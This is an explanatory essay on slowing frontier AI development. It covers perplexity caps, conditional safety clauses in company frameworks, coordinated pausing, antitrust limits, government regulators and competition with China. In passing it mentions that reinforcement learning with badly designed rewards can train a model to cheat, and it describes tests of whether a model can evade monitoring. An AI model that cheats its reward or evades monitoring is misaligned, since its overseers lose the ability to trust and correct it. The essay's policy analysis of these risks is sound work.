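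Formally, each limit would depend on a company's own safeguards, not on what its rivals do. But OpenAI wants shared limits so that careful companies won't fall behind. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. OpenAI might therefore find the limits hard to keep if others ignored them. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

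OpenAI did publish its own scores without waiting for an agreement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's equivalent figures in reply (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI had accepted a small disadvantage, and Anthropic reciprocated without being threatened.

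Sharing figures is much easier than slowing down, though. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity reflects only a model's pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to improve it at tasks such as programming. This can make a model much better without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss is another way to express perplexity, and the capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

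| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that the limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to cheat.

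Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a year under a cap would bring about as much progress as six months without one, so every company could obey the cap and still be racing. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once companies put all their effort into the methods the cap allowed.

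Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next. These would be harder to game than a single number, but someone would have to judge the results.

### Promises that depend on what competitors do

Many developers have published safety frameworks. A policy director at the evaluation group METR describes these as conditional red lines, under which the company adds a certain protection if a model reaches a certain capability (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*).

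Some frameworks have also made a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

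These clauses resemble tit-for-tat, because a company keeps its safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs. But they are a weak deterrent. A reckless company loses little when a careful one lowers its standards, and it may even welcome the change, since it no longer looks unusually reckless. The usual defence is that once somebody else has created the danger, one more company adds little to it. But each company in turn could use that argument, and the combined danger they add might not be small.

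Some triggers are also harder to verify than others. Outsiders can usually see that a rival has released a model, but a clause that applies when a rival is about to pass a threshold depends on a forecast. If five companies each had a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival had fallen short, there would be a 23% chance of at least one mistake in a year, and one mistake could set off the other companies' clauses. OpenAI's requirements to confirm and announce the change should make this chain reaction less likely. To help wind down a race, a clause would also need to specify when the company must restore the safeguard.

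*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes the opposite reaction to danger. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and other developers are notified. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after reaching safety thresholds. However, a company that kept its test results secret could carry on while its rivals stopped, so the scheme needs honest reporting or an outside tester.

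### What competition law lets companies agree

In the United States, a joint pause might be illegal under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A good motive may not make the pause legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

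Companies have more legal freedom when they act independently. One can delay a model, and another can decide on its own to do the same. They can also lobby together for a law and, with some care, develop technical standards. A promise to hold back for as long as a rival does is riskier, because it looks more like an agreement. Even offering this publicly might carry legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as unfair competition.

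This puts the law at odds with the game theory, in which a conditional promise is safer for the company making it than an unconditional one. Under OpenAI's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually, which may also be a legal advantage. How a court would treat a genuine safety pause is uncertain. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting agreements to pause or by requiring the pause.

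### A regulator that can say no

If a regulator punishes a breakout, no rival has to drop a safeguard in response. The punishment falls on the offender, and the regulator does not lose a commercial race by imposing it.

Suppose breaking a rule is worth an extra 0.4 to a company, as in the prisoner's dilemma when its rival holds back. If a regulator catches the violation, it blocks the model and fines the company. Blocking alone would leave the company where it started, so it would have nothing to lose by trying. With a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of 0.4 would deter it, and with an 80% chance, a fine of 0.1 would be enough.

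Amodei wants the government to be able to block the public release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. If it could block only public releases, a company could keep a powerful model private and use it to build the next one. Amodei also wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this requirement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Bills before Congress would also let a federal regulator block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

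Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up, and that the voluntary monitoring Anthropic has accepted lacks such backing. Mowshowitz worries that companies could game mandatory risk reports too, and says Anthropic has already written one safety document for California's law and kept another for its real policy. Inspectors inside the companies might help if they could report their findings to someone with the power to act.

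Whom the law covers also matters. A framework that Anthropic published in June would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A 10^26 threshold would have missed those models. Anthropic wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on capabilities.

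Lifland supports giving the government authority to block models but would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Compliance with a limit on computing power is easier to check. A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger, but a company and its regulator could argue for months over whether the safeguards were good enough.

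Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that such a regulator would be a single point of failure and that large companies could write the rules to keep out competitors. Any costly regulation carries the second risk, though the thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt small companies.

### Rivals abroad

Moving enforcement to the government solves the problem of credibility between companies, but the same problem can return between states. An American regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, so it might hesitate to block an American company. Companies that expected this would take the regulator's threats less seriously.

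How serious this is depends on how quickly China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American progress closely. They learn from American models and published methods, and sometimes benefit from theft. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and keep a lead, although limits on training would shrink that lead more than delayed releases would.

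The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for starting with domestic rules. Amodei would add tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. These measures might slow a foreign rival, but unlike a regulator's order, they couldn't make it stop. They also give China less reason to cooperate.

A lead of several months would allow only a short slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.
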